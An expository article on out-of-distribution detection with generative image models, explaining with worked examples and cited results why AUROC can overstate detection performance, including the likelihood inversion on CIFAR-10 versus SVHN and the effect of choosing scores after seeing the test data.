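# Why AUROC can overstate how well generative models detect out-of-distribution inputs

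## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. A detector gives each input a score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC ranges from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the expected result of random guessing and 1 means that every OOD input scores higher than every in-distribution input.

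An AUROC of 0.99 means only that if we draw one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution input at random from the test data, the detector will give the out-of-distribution input the higher score about 99 times in 100. But users rarely see inputs in such pairs. They see them one at a time, must set a threshold in advance, and don't know what kind of out-of-distribution input will come next.

### The task and the usual test

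A classifier returns an answer for any input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network picked a digit with 91% confidence. They worried that in settings like medical diagnosis, a model may keep classifying confidently when it should pass the case to a human. A skin-lesion classifier, for instance, may receive a photograph of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion.

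Generative models were brought into out-of-distribution detection to screen a classifier's inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Christopher Bishop, who proposed in 1994 fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to predict wherever that density is low, because the classifier probably saw too few examples there to be reliable.

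An unusual input is not necessarily OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an outlier can be a rare but legitimate draw from the training distribution. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally, using an in-distribution (ID) density p_id(x) and an OOD density p_ood(x). The best possible score is their ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x), because no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate. A generative model trained on ID data can estimate only the denominator. Using its density alone as a score amounts to treating p_ood as constant, as if OOD inputs were equally likely to lie anywhere in the space of possible images, when real OOD images are far from evenly spread.

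Nobody can sample from everything outside the training distribution, so researchers use a second dataset as a substitute. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to train on one dataset and use the others as OOD data. The trained model scores held-out images from its own dataset and images from another. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

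A handful of small image datasets recur in these tests:

- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, 10,000 of them for testing. Each measures 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers for a detector to reduce to one.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and comes from the same parent collection, but has 100 classes of 600 images each.
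- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits from house numbers on Google Street View, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test images.
- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities' faces, according to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*.
- TinyImageNet has 100,000 photographs in 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.

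Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's official training and test images do not follow the same distribution. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a pretrained classifier extracts from two sets of images. Two random subsets of the training images were 3.3 apart, while a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. When they trained a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder on SVHN, both models gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. A researcher who uses SVHN as the ID data and scores by likelihood is therefore using held-out images that are too easy, which probably makes the gap to foreign images look wider than it is. Mixing the two sets and splitting them again removed the mismatch.

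The choice of ID and OOD datasets affects AUROC far more. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA each as ID data against the other three, which gave twelve pairs. Its detector averaged 0.897 over these pairs, but the individual results varied widely. With CelebA as ID, it reached 1.000 against all three other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, it reached 0.876. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CelebA as OOD, it reached 0.544, barely better than guessing, even though a person could easily tell a celebrity's face from a CIFAR-100 photograph of a tractor.

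AUROC can change even when the same two datasets swap roles. The diffusion-based detector in *EigenScore* (2025) scored 0.884 with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, but 0.652 with the roles exchanged. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore applies only to a specific combination of detector, training set and OOD set, and it depends heavily on whether the OOD images differ in content or in low-level pixel statistics.

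### Four families of generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new samples from it. Four families of generative models matter for OOD detection. Depending on the family, a model gives an exact likelihood p(x) for an image x (the density it assigns to x), a bound on that likelihood, or a reconstruction of the image.

An *autoregressive model* treats an image as a sequence of pixel values and predicts each value from those before it. The product of the predicted probabilities, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on to the last pixel, is the exact likelihood of the image. Nalisnick and his co-authors tested one such model, PixelCNN.

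A *normalizing flow* sends the image through an invertible function f to a vector with the same number of entries. The designer has given that vector a simple density q, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is again exact, by the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the log-determinant of the Jacobian, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

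A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Computing the exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible code, which is infeasible, so training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. The decoder's output is also a reconstruction that can be compared with the original image.

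A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε to give xₜ = αₜx + βₜε, where the coefficients αₜ and βₜ set how much of the image remains, and a network learns to recover x from xₜ. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and denoises it in many small steps. For detection, the model can score a test image with a bound on the likelihood, which *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses in place of the exact value. It can also add noise to the test image, reconstruct the image with the network, and measure the squared distance between the reconstruction and the original.

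Both kinds of score assume that a trained model will give higher likelihoods to images like its training data than to other images, or reconstruct them more accurately. This assumption can fail. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN digits than to CIFAR-10 images.

### From scores to AUROC

From here on, OOD is the positive class and a higher score means "more likely to be OOD". A likelihood must therefore be negated to serve as a score, while a reconstruction error can be used as is. The detector flags an input when its score exceeds the threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so reducing false positives this way usually means missing more OOD inputs.

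In a small example, four ID inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD inputs have scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 4.5 flags the OOD inputs at 5, 7 and 8 and the ID input at 6, which gives a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25.

AUROC asks for no threshold. It compares every OOD input with every ID input, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs here, and counts how often the OOD input has the higher score:

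| OOD score | ID scores below it | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |

That is 14 pairs out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.875. The two lost pairs both involve the ID input at 6, which outscores the OOD inputs at 4 and 5. A tie counts as half a win. If the OOD score of 5 were 6 instead, that input would win three pairs and tie one, and the AUROC would rise to 14.5/16, or about 0.906. In general

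AUROC = P(OOD score > ID score) + ½ P(OOD score = ID score)

where each comparison takes one random input from each group.

The same eight numbers also give the ROC curve, which plots TPR (vertical axis) against FPR (horizontal axis) as the threshold changes. With a threshold above 8, the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where both rates are 0. Lowering the threshold past 8 and 7 flags two OOD inputs, and the curve rises vertically to a TPR of 0.5. Passing 6 flags an ID input, which moves the curve right to an FPR of 0.25. Passing 5 and 4 flags the other two OOD inputs and raises the TPR to 1. Passing 3, 2 and 1 flags the remaining ID inputs and moves the curve along the top edge to the right-hand corner, where the detector flags everything.

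The area under this staircase equals the share of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher. This follows from dividing the area into four columns, one for each ID input, each 0.25 wide. Each column's height is the share of OOD inputs that outscore that ID input, which is two out of four for the ID input at 6 and four out of four for the other three. The area is 0.25 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.875, the same number as before. The argument works for samples of any size. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets form about 260 million pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 between them would leave the equivalent of about 2.6 million pairs in the wrong order.

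Papers do not agree on which class is positive. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that some treat ID inputs as positive, others treat OOD inputs as positive, and some do not state their choice. The choice can change what a published number means, as with the "FPR at 95% TPR" that many papers report. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), where ID is positive, this is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of ID images. With OOD as positive, the same metric is the share of ID images that the detector flags as OOD when it flags 95% of OOD images. In the eight-score example, at a TPR of 100%, the FPR is 0.5 with ID as positive and 0.25 with OOD as positive.

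Swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Doing only one of the two turns an AUROC of 0.875 into 0.125.

Hendrycks and Gimpel did much to make AUROC the standard metric. They wanted to compare detectors without first deciding how many false alarms are worth one more catch, since that depends on the application. Accuracy is misleading when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. If that detector gives every input the same score, its AUROC is only 0.5, the chance level, because every pair of in-distribution and OOD inputs is a tie. Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed a scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, that rates an AUROC of 90% or more as "excellent". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no work on OOD detection that omitted AUROC, and Paplhám and colleagues still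 call it the standard metric in 2026.

AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, the share of a detector's inputs that are OOD. TPR is calculated only from OOD inputs and FPR only from ID inputs, so the relative size of the two groups affects neither. If we replace each of the four ID scores with a hundred copies, 1,400 of the resulting 1,600 pairs are ranked correctly, and the AUROC is still 0.875. This is convenient for benchmarks, because two laboratories can mix ID and OOD images in different proportions and still compare results. It is less helpful to users, because the number of false alarms per correctly detected OOD input depends heavily on the base rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in the same paper that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes have very different base rates.

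## Scoring inputs by likelihood

The simplest score from a generative model is the negative log-likelihood, s(x) = −log p(x). Papers often quote it in bits per dimension, using the base-2 logarithm and dividing by the number of pixel values. If two 32-by-32 colour images differ by one bit per dimension, one has 2³⁰⁷² times the density of the other, a ratio with 925 digits.

A density must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so when training raises it at the training images, it has to fall somewhere else. Researchers had good reason to expect this score to work because the density could plausibly fall at images unlike the training data, but the constraint doesn't determine where it falls. The space of images made of 3,072 numbers is so large that a density can be close to zero almost everywhere in it and still be high at photographs of house numbers.

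### The inversion

Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow, a normalizing flow, can assign higher likelihoods to images from an unfamiliar dataset than to test images from the dataset it was trained on. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN images of house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on greyscale images of clothing (FashionMNIST) averaged 2.96 on new clothing images and 1.83 on handwritten digits (MNIST). Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

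They also ruled out several simple explanations. The whole SVHN histogram had shifted, so a few odd images did not explain the difference in averages. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. The log-determinant term of the change-of-variables formula seemed to be the cause at first, because it was much higher for SVHN, but a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. The effect occurred in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, as it should.

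Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the same reversal using AUROC. Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 0.938 against shrunken ImageNet photographs, 0.756 against CelebA and 0.075 against SVHN.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with autoregressive models on six pairs of datasets. The last two columns of the table show results for attempted repairs, discussed below.

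| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the likelihood score gets an AUROC of 0.88 against celebrity faces (CelebA) and 0.16 against house numbers. An AUROC of 0.16 means that when a CIFAR-10 photograph is paired with a house number, the model assigns the photograph the lower likelihood in 84% of pairs. A researcher who tested only on CelebA would have reported 0.88 and missed this failure.

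### The same inversion with two Gaussians

The effect does not need images or neural networks. Suppose that ID inputs are vectors of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and that OOD inputs are the same except that each number has a standard deviation of 0.9. Suppose also that the model is perfect, so p is the true ID density. Then

−log p(x) = ½‖x‖² + constant

and the score depends only on the squared length ‖x‖², the sum of the 3,072 squared entries. For ID inputs this sum has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. For OOD inputs both figures shrink by a factor of 0.9² = 0.81, to about 2,488 and 64.

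The scores of the in-distribution and OOD inputs are 584 apart, more than seven times the larger spread, but the OOD inputs are scored as more likely. The AUROC is therefore roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹.

The density is highest at the origin, but ID inputs almost never fall near it, because a small ball around the origin has so little volume in 3,072 dimensions that it contains almost no probability despite the high density. Nearly all ID inputs lie in a thin shell at distance √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin. The OOD inputs lie in a slightly smaller shell, where the density is higher.

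A two-sided test fixes this case. It scores an input by how far its squared length is from the ID average in either direction, |‖x‖² − 3,072|. An ID input typically scores less than 100 and an OOD input about 584, so the AUROC is within a few parts in a hundred million of 1. The detector still uses the same model and the same single number per input, so the improvement comes only from how that number is converted to a score.

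Nalisnick and colleagues argued that something similar happens with real images. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around a mean that the two datasets roughly share. The average log-likelihood of the OOD data then exceeds that of the ID data by about

½ Tr[∇² log p · (Σ_ood − Σ_id)]

where Σ_ood and Σ_id are the covariances of the two datasets and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-density. In the Gaussian example the curvature is −1 in every direction and the variances differ by −0.19, which gives ½ × 3,072 × 0.19 ≈ 292. That is half of 584, the exact gap. For the version of Glow with a constant log-determinant, the curvature is negative whatever weights the network has learned, and SVHN has a smaller pixel variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. SVHN must therefore come out ahead. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They checked the idea by moving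 pixel values toward mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

The approximation is crude because it assumes equal means and covers only one restricted kind of flow. Still, it shows that we shouldn't expect longer training or a different random seed to remove the inversion.

### Typicality

The Gaussian example suggests that the model's densities may be correct and that likelihood is the wrong score to use. Choi and colleagues raised this possibility, Nalisnick and colleagues built a test on it in 2019, and Wang and colleagues developed it further. On this view, images of house numbers may have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution even though sampling from it would almost never produce them, just as samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near the origin, where its density is highest. A detector should then check whether an input belongs to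 the *typical set*, where nearly all of the probability lies.

The term comes from information theory, which defines it for long sequences. A sequence x₁, …, xₙ of independent draws from p is typical if its average surprise is within ε of the entropy H, the average surprise expected under p:

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) Σ log p(xⱼ) ≤ H + ε

For large n, almost every sampled sequence is typical, although the single most probable sequence may not be. The definition does not carry over directly to images, because an image is not a long run of independent draws. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they know of no result that guarantees the same concentration for image distributions in general.

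An ordinary multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, with no deep network involved, shows the same pattern as the deep models. Its likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.77 against CelebA and 0.02 against SVHN. This suggests that the pattern does not come from a defect peculiar to deep networks.

Direct tests of typicality have worked less well. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 should map CIFAR-10 images to vectors about 55.4 from the origin, as in the Gaussian example. Choi and colleagues found that the average distance was between 42 and 54 for each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. When they scored images by how far this distance was from the expected value, the AUROC was 0.744 against SVHN but 0.229 against CelebA. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a test may need a model far more accurate than is needed to produce convincing pictures.

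*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) makes the sharper objection that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In a long string of coin flips where each flip gives 1 with probability 0.75, typical strings contain about 75% ones, so the string of all ones is not typical. But the all-ones string is more probable than any particular typical string. Replacing one typical string in the set with the all-ones string therefore gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. It is then hard to justify counting the all-ones string as OOD under the first set, or the removed string as OOD under the second.

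### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues think a model of CIFAR-10 is wrong if it assigns high density to house numbers. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many images they drew, so the true density there should be zero. They admit that this assumption is untestable.

Two propositions support their case. The first says that if a score is computed from the ID distribution, even with perfect knowledge of it, and gives many different inputs the same value, then some OOD distribution exists on which the score does no better than guessing. Moving probability in the ID distribution between inputs with the same score creates such an OOD distribution, because it changes the distribution over inputs but not the distribution of scores. Every threshold then flags equal shares of ID and OOD inputs, so the ROC curve is the diagonal and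 the AUROC is 0.5.

In the 3,072-dimensional example, we can replace each ID vector with one of the same length whose entries are all equal, which is a flat grey square when viewed as an image. Anyone could easily tell these squares from Gaussian noise, but their squared lengths have the same distribution as those of the original vectors, so the likelihood score and the two-sided test both have an AUROC of 0.5. No score works for every kind of OOD data, so researchers have to say which kinds matter.

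Zhang and colleagues use their second proposition to argue against typicality. If the OOD distribution puts some probability on inputs that the ID distribution can also produce, no test is perfect, because a perfect test would have to both accept and reject those inputs. If typicality is right, house numbers lie inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, so no test could separate the two datasets perfectly, which Zhang and colleagues find implausible.

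This second argument is probably weaker than it looks. The two Gaussians above overlap everywhere, so the proposition rules out a perfect AUROC for them, but the two-sided test falls short of one by only a few parts in a hundred million. A benchmark with 10,000 test images could not detect so small a difference, so its results could still look perfect.

Zhang and colleagues also show how small the error could be. Suppose the ID distribution consists of a million equally likely images and the OOD distribution of 10,000 others. A model moves 1% of its probability from the ID images to the OOD images, spread evenly. The probability of each ID image drops from 10⁻⁶ to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, while each OOD image gets 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶. Every OOD image is now more probable than every ID image, so the likelihood AUROC is 0. Yet the model still generates ID images 99% of the time, and its average negative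 log-likelihood on them rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With 100 OOD images, the model would need to move only 0.01% of its probability, and the average would rise to 13.8156. The error would therefore go unnoticed in both the samples and the average negative log-likelihood, the usual measure of model quality.

To test whether existing networks could do better, researchers trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, to raise the likelihood of clothing images and lower that of handwritten digits. The AUROC on this pair rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the likelihood of clothing fell only slightly. The architecture can therefore represent a density that separates the two datasets, but ordinary training does not find it. The score of 1.000 does not measure how well the model detects unfamiliar data, because the model had been trained to reject digits.

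Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) give the best reply to the estimation-error account in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with samples generated by the model itself, so that the model's density was by construction the correct density of the ID data, with no estimation error. The inversion got worse, with the likelihood AUROC against SVHN falling from 0.063 to 0.014 for a flow and from 0.064 to 0.000 for a diffusion model.

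So a density can be exactly right for data that look much like CIFAR-10 and still be higher for images of house numbers, which shows that an inversion can occur without estimation error. This does not prove that the real CIFAR-10 distribution has this property, and Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the two datasets do not overlap.

Better OOD detection on one pair of datasets is weak evidence of a better generative model, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They treated a large pretrained Glow as the true distribution, briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples, and tested how well each model's likelihoods separated such samples from CelebA faces. The true density had an AUROC of 0.96, and the poor copy had 0.98. The copy assigned lower likelihoods to both the samples and the faces, but the drop was larger for the faces.

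### Shared low-level features and input complexity

Neither account so far explains why house numbers get a high density. Schirrmeister and co-authors (2020) argued that the convolutional layers in normalizing flows respond mainly to fine local detail, such as sharp edges and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. All natural photographs share these features, so a model that has learned them from dogs and trucks will also respond to them in house numbers. When the researchers replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, detection on the troublesome pairs improved, even though the models' likelihoods got worse.

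Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, proposed a simpler version, in which likelihood mostly measures how plain an image is. They scored a dozen datasets with models trained on CIFAR-10. Flat colours had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters on black backgrounds, SVHN, CIFAR-10 itself, and busier photographs. Random noise had a much lower likelihood than any of these. They then simplified noise images in steps, averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

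They then measured complexity by the size of an image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, file size and likelihood had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger across all the datasets. Used alone as an OOD score, PNG file size gets an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN. The trained PixelCNN++ does little better on this pair, with an AUROC of 0.083.

However, the likelihood must contain some information besides complexity, because file size gets 0.414 against CelebA, while PixelCNN++ gets 0.624. Kamkari and colleagues also point out that the low-level accounts explain why a model's density might be high at house numbers, but not why the model never generates any.

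### Low-dimensional data

Probability is density times volume, so a model can assign a very high density to a region and still almost never generate anything from it, if the region is thin enough. Kamkari and colleagues think that simple datasets occupy such thin regions because their images vary in fewer independent directions. An image's *local intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and stay among similar images.

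They illustrate this with a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The first, which stands for ID data, is shaped like a pancake, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The second, which stands for OOD data, is shaped like a needle, with a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. Samples come from the needle with a small probability δ. The density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the pancake whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, for example, it is about ten times higher, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

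This would explain why the inversion occurs only when the OOD data are simpler than the ID data. If the OOD data varied in more directions than the ID data, a high density there would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would visibly generate such images. Simpler data can have a high density and still rarely appear in the model's samples.

The measurements agree for the standard pairs. Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension from the trained model. For a flow, they counted the directions in which a small change to the latent vector noticeably changes the image. Using low dimension alone to detect OOD images gave an AUROC of 0.936 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC was 0.014, because the OOD images were now the more complex ones.

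The account is less useful when the two datasets are about equally complex. It also depends on estimates that are hard to check. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator for diffusion models gives very different values from older methods on images, and suggest that it works because only the ranking of the images matters.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raised a more basic problem, which is that a density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information in an image, but it stretches some regions of the input space and squeezes others, which changes the densities there. A suitable change of coordinates can put the densities of different inputs in almost any order.

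The Gaussian example shows how large this effect can be. If we replace each of the 3,072 numbers with its percentile under the standard normal distribution, we lose no information, because the conversion is reversible. But the ID inputs are now spread evenly over a cube, with density 1 everywhere in it. A perfect model therefore gives every input the same score, and the likelihood AUROC goes from almost 0 to exactly 0.5, even though the data are as easy to separate as before.

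Zhang and colleagues reply that the choice of coordinates cannot matter for inputs that the ID distribution never produces, because those inputs have zero density in any coordinates. This is true of an ideal model, but the models in use give every image some positive density, so a change of coordinates can still alter how they rank images.

The coordinate argument also cannot be the full explanation. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities, yet the model still shows the inversion.

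These accounts conflict less than the papers sometimes suggest. Low-level features and complexity explain which images get too high a likelihood, and thin regions explain how a model can give images high likelihood without generating them. The typicality and estimation-error accounts differ on whether the true distribution also gives these images high density. That question may have no answer, because nobody can evaluate the true density of photographs.

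### Five repairs and what they assume

Each account suggests a different way to correct the score. In the table, d is the number of pixel values.

| Repair | Score or rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | log p_b(x) − log p(x), where p_b is a second "background" model | The background model learns the misleading pixel statistics but not the content |
| Complexity correction | −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension | A general-purpose compressor is a fair stand-in for the OOD distribution |
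| Two-sided test | \|log p(x) − m\|, where m is the average log-likelihood of the training data | OOD likelihoods lie further from m than ID likelihoods do |
| Likelihood plus local dimension | Flag x if its log-likelihood is below a or its local dimension is below b | OOD images with a high likelihood vary in fewer directions than ID images |
| Likelihood of features | −log p(h(x)), where an encoder h turns the image into features | The features keep the differences that matter and drop the rest |

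The first two approximate the best possible score, the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), by guessing the unknown numerator, so the result can only be as good as that guess. A ratio of two densities also has the advantage of not depending on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Ren and co-authors (2019) trained the background model on ID images with randomly altered pixels. The alterations destroy the content but keep much of the general texture. Wang and colleagues tested this method with CIFAR-10 as ID data. With PixelCNN++, its AUROC was 0.89 against CelebA and 0.79 against SVHN, but 0.04 against flat colours. With a VAE, its AUROC was 0.96 against SVHN, but 0.22 against CelebA and 0.00 against pure noise, which any detector should catch.

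Serrà and colleagues proposed the complexity correction. With Glow, it raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 and against CelebA from 0.621 to 0.863. Against CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but some of the 0.736 probably reflects that the images were new to the model rather than from a different distribution. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the CIFAR-10 images that the model had trained on, not with new ones. When they treated CIFAR-10 test images as OOD, the AUROC was 0.618, which means that a new image from the training distribution got a higher OOD score than a training image 62% of the time.

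The likelihood-ratio column in the first table shows results for this same correction, since Wang and colleagues used an image compressor as the second model. Its AUROC ranges from 1.00, with CelebA as ID and SVHN as OOD, down to 0.39, with TinyImageNet as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. They also used an image generator to make OOD images slightly more complex than the ID images, which breaks the correction's assumption. In that test, the plain likelihood of an autoregressive model had an AUROC of 0.61, and the correction lowered it to 0.48.

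The two-sided test is the single-image form of the typicality test, which Nalisnick and co-authors designed mainly for groups of inputs. It avoids the worst failures of plain likelihood, with a lowest AUROC of 0.55 in the first table, compared with 0.05. But it ignores whether an input's likelihood is above or below the ID average, which is sometimes useful information. In the PixelCNN++ experiments of Serrà and colleagues, the AUROC against CelebA was 0.624 with plain likelihood and 0.414 with the two-sided test, because the faces' likelihoods tended to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of the CIFAR-10 images were. Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a sequence that repeats the same two numbers, scaled so that its squared length is exactly the ID average. The two-sided test gives this sequence a score of zero, which ranks it as the most familiar input possible, so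 the AUROC would be 0. Their own method, which checks for leftover correlations between pixels, detects the sequence easily.

Kamkari and colleagues combined likelihood with local dimension to score inputs using a flow trained on CIFAR-10. This raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.063 with likelihood alone to 0.936. The combined method's AUROC was 0.655 against CelebA and 0.562 against CIFAR-100, which is neither clearly simpler nor clearly more complex than CIFAR-10.

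The last fix is to compute the likelihood of an image's features instead of its pixels. Kirichenko and co-authors (2020) and Loaiza-Ganem and co-authors (2022) passed images through an encoder that captures their content, then fitted the density to the resulting features. This amounts to choosing coordinates in which the density no longer responds to fine texture. However, the encoder limits what the detector can find. If a foreign image and a familiar one have the same features, no density model fitted to those features can tell them apart.

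A score that detects OOD inputs almost perfectly in one study can fail in others. Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models and scored each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the log-likelihood across the five, treating low values as OOD. The AUROC was 1.000 against SVHN and 0.997 against CelebA. This puzzled them, because they had also shown with a toy example that the score should not be able to detect atypical inputs. Wang and colleagues later tried the score with VAEs and got an AUROC of 0.14 against SVHN. They note that two other groups had seen it fail on SVHN with autoregressive models and flows.

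### Choosing the score after seeing the OOD data

Reversing the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.16 into 0.84. The reversed score would be a legitimate detector if someone had chosen it in advance, but it would also lower the AUROC on CelebA from 0.88 to 0.12.

Choosing the score's direction separately for each OOD set can greatly raise the average AUROC. Over the six pairs that Wang and colleagues tested, plain likelihood averages 0.39, and reversing the score for all six gives 0.61. Reversing it only for the OOD sets where that helps raises the average to 0.84. The model and the images are the same in all three cases, so the last 0.23 comes entirely from using the OOD sets to choose the direction.

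The Gaussian example shows why modelling cannot replace that knowledge. The reversed likelihood is the best possible score when the OOD inputs have a standard deviation of 0.9, and its AUROC is almost 1, but its AUROC falls to almost 0 when their standard deviation is 1.1. The ID data and the ID model are identical in both cases, so we cannot use them to decide whether to reverse the likelihood.

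Choosing among repairs has the same effect, though less obviously. In the table from Wang and colleagues, the two-sided test averages 0.76 and the likelihood ratio 0.78. Taking the best of the three scores separately for each pair gives an average of 0.87. No actual detector achieves this, because a user would have to know which kind of OOD input was coming to pick the right score.

Tuning a parameter can also make AUROC overstate detection performance. Kamkari and colleagues wrote the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction in a common form, log p(x) + λ·m(x), where m(x) is the correction and λ its weight. They found that the values of λ that fix detection when the OOD data are simpler tend to worsen it when the OOD data are more complex. They reported these rival methods at their best λ, which favors the rivals, but a user could not count on getting the same results.

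The AUROC that Kamkari and colleagues report for their own method has a subtler problem. The method has two thresholds, one for likelihood and one for dimension, so it does not produce a single ROC curve. Each pair of thresholds gives a point, and the points fill a region. Kamkari and colleagues computed the points for 500,000 pairs, kept the upper edge of the region, and reported the area under that edge as the AUROC. At each false-positive rate, they therefore used the pair that caught the most images from this particular OOD set.

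One consequence is that the combined rule can hardly do worse than either of its parts, because setting one threshold so low that it never flags anything leaves the other part on its own. In the four pairings for which they report the parts separately, the combined figure is simply the better of the two:

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | Low dimension alone | Both, best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
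| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

The diffusion models show the same pattern as the flows. The published AUROC is what one would get by using the OOD labels to choose the right score for each dataset pair.

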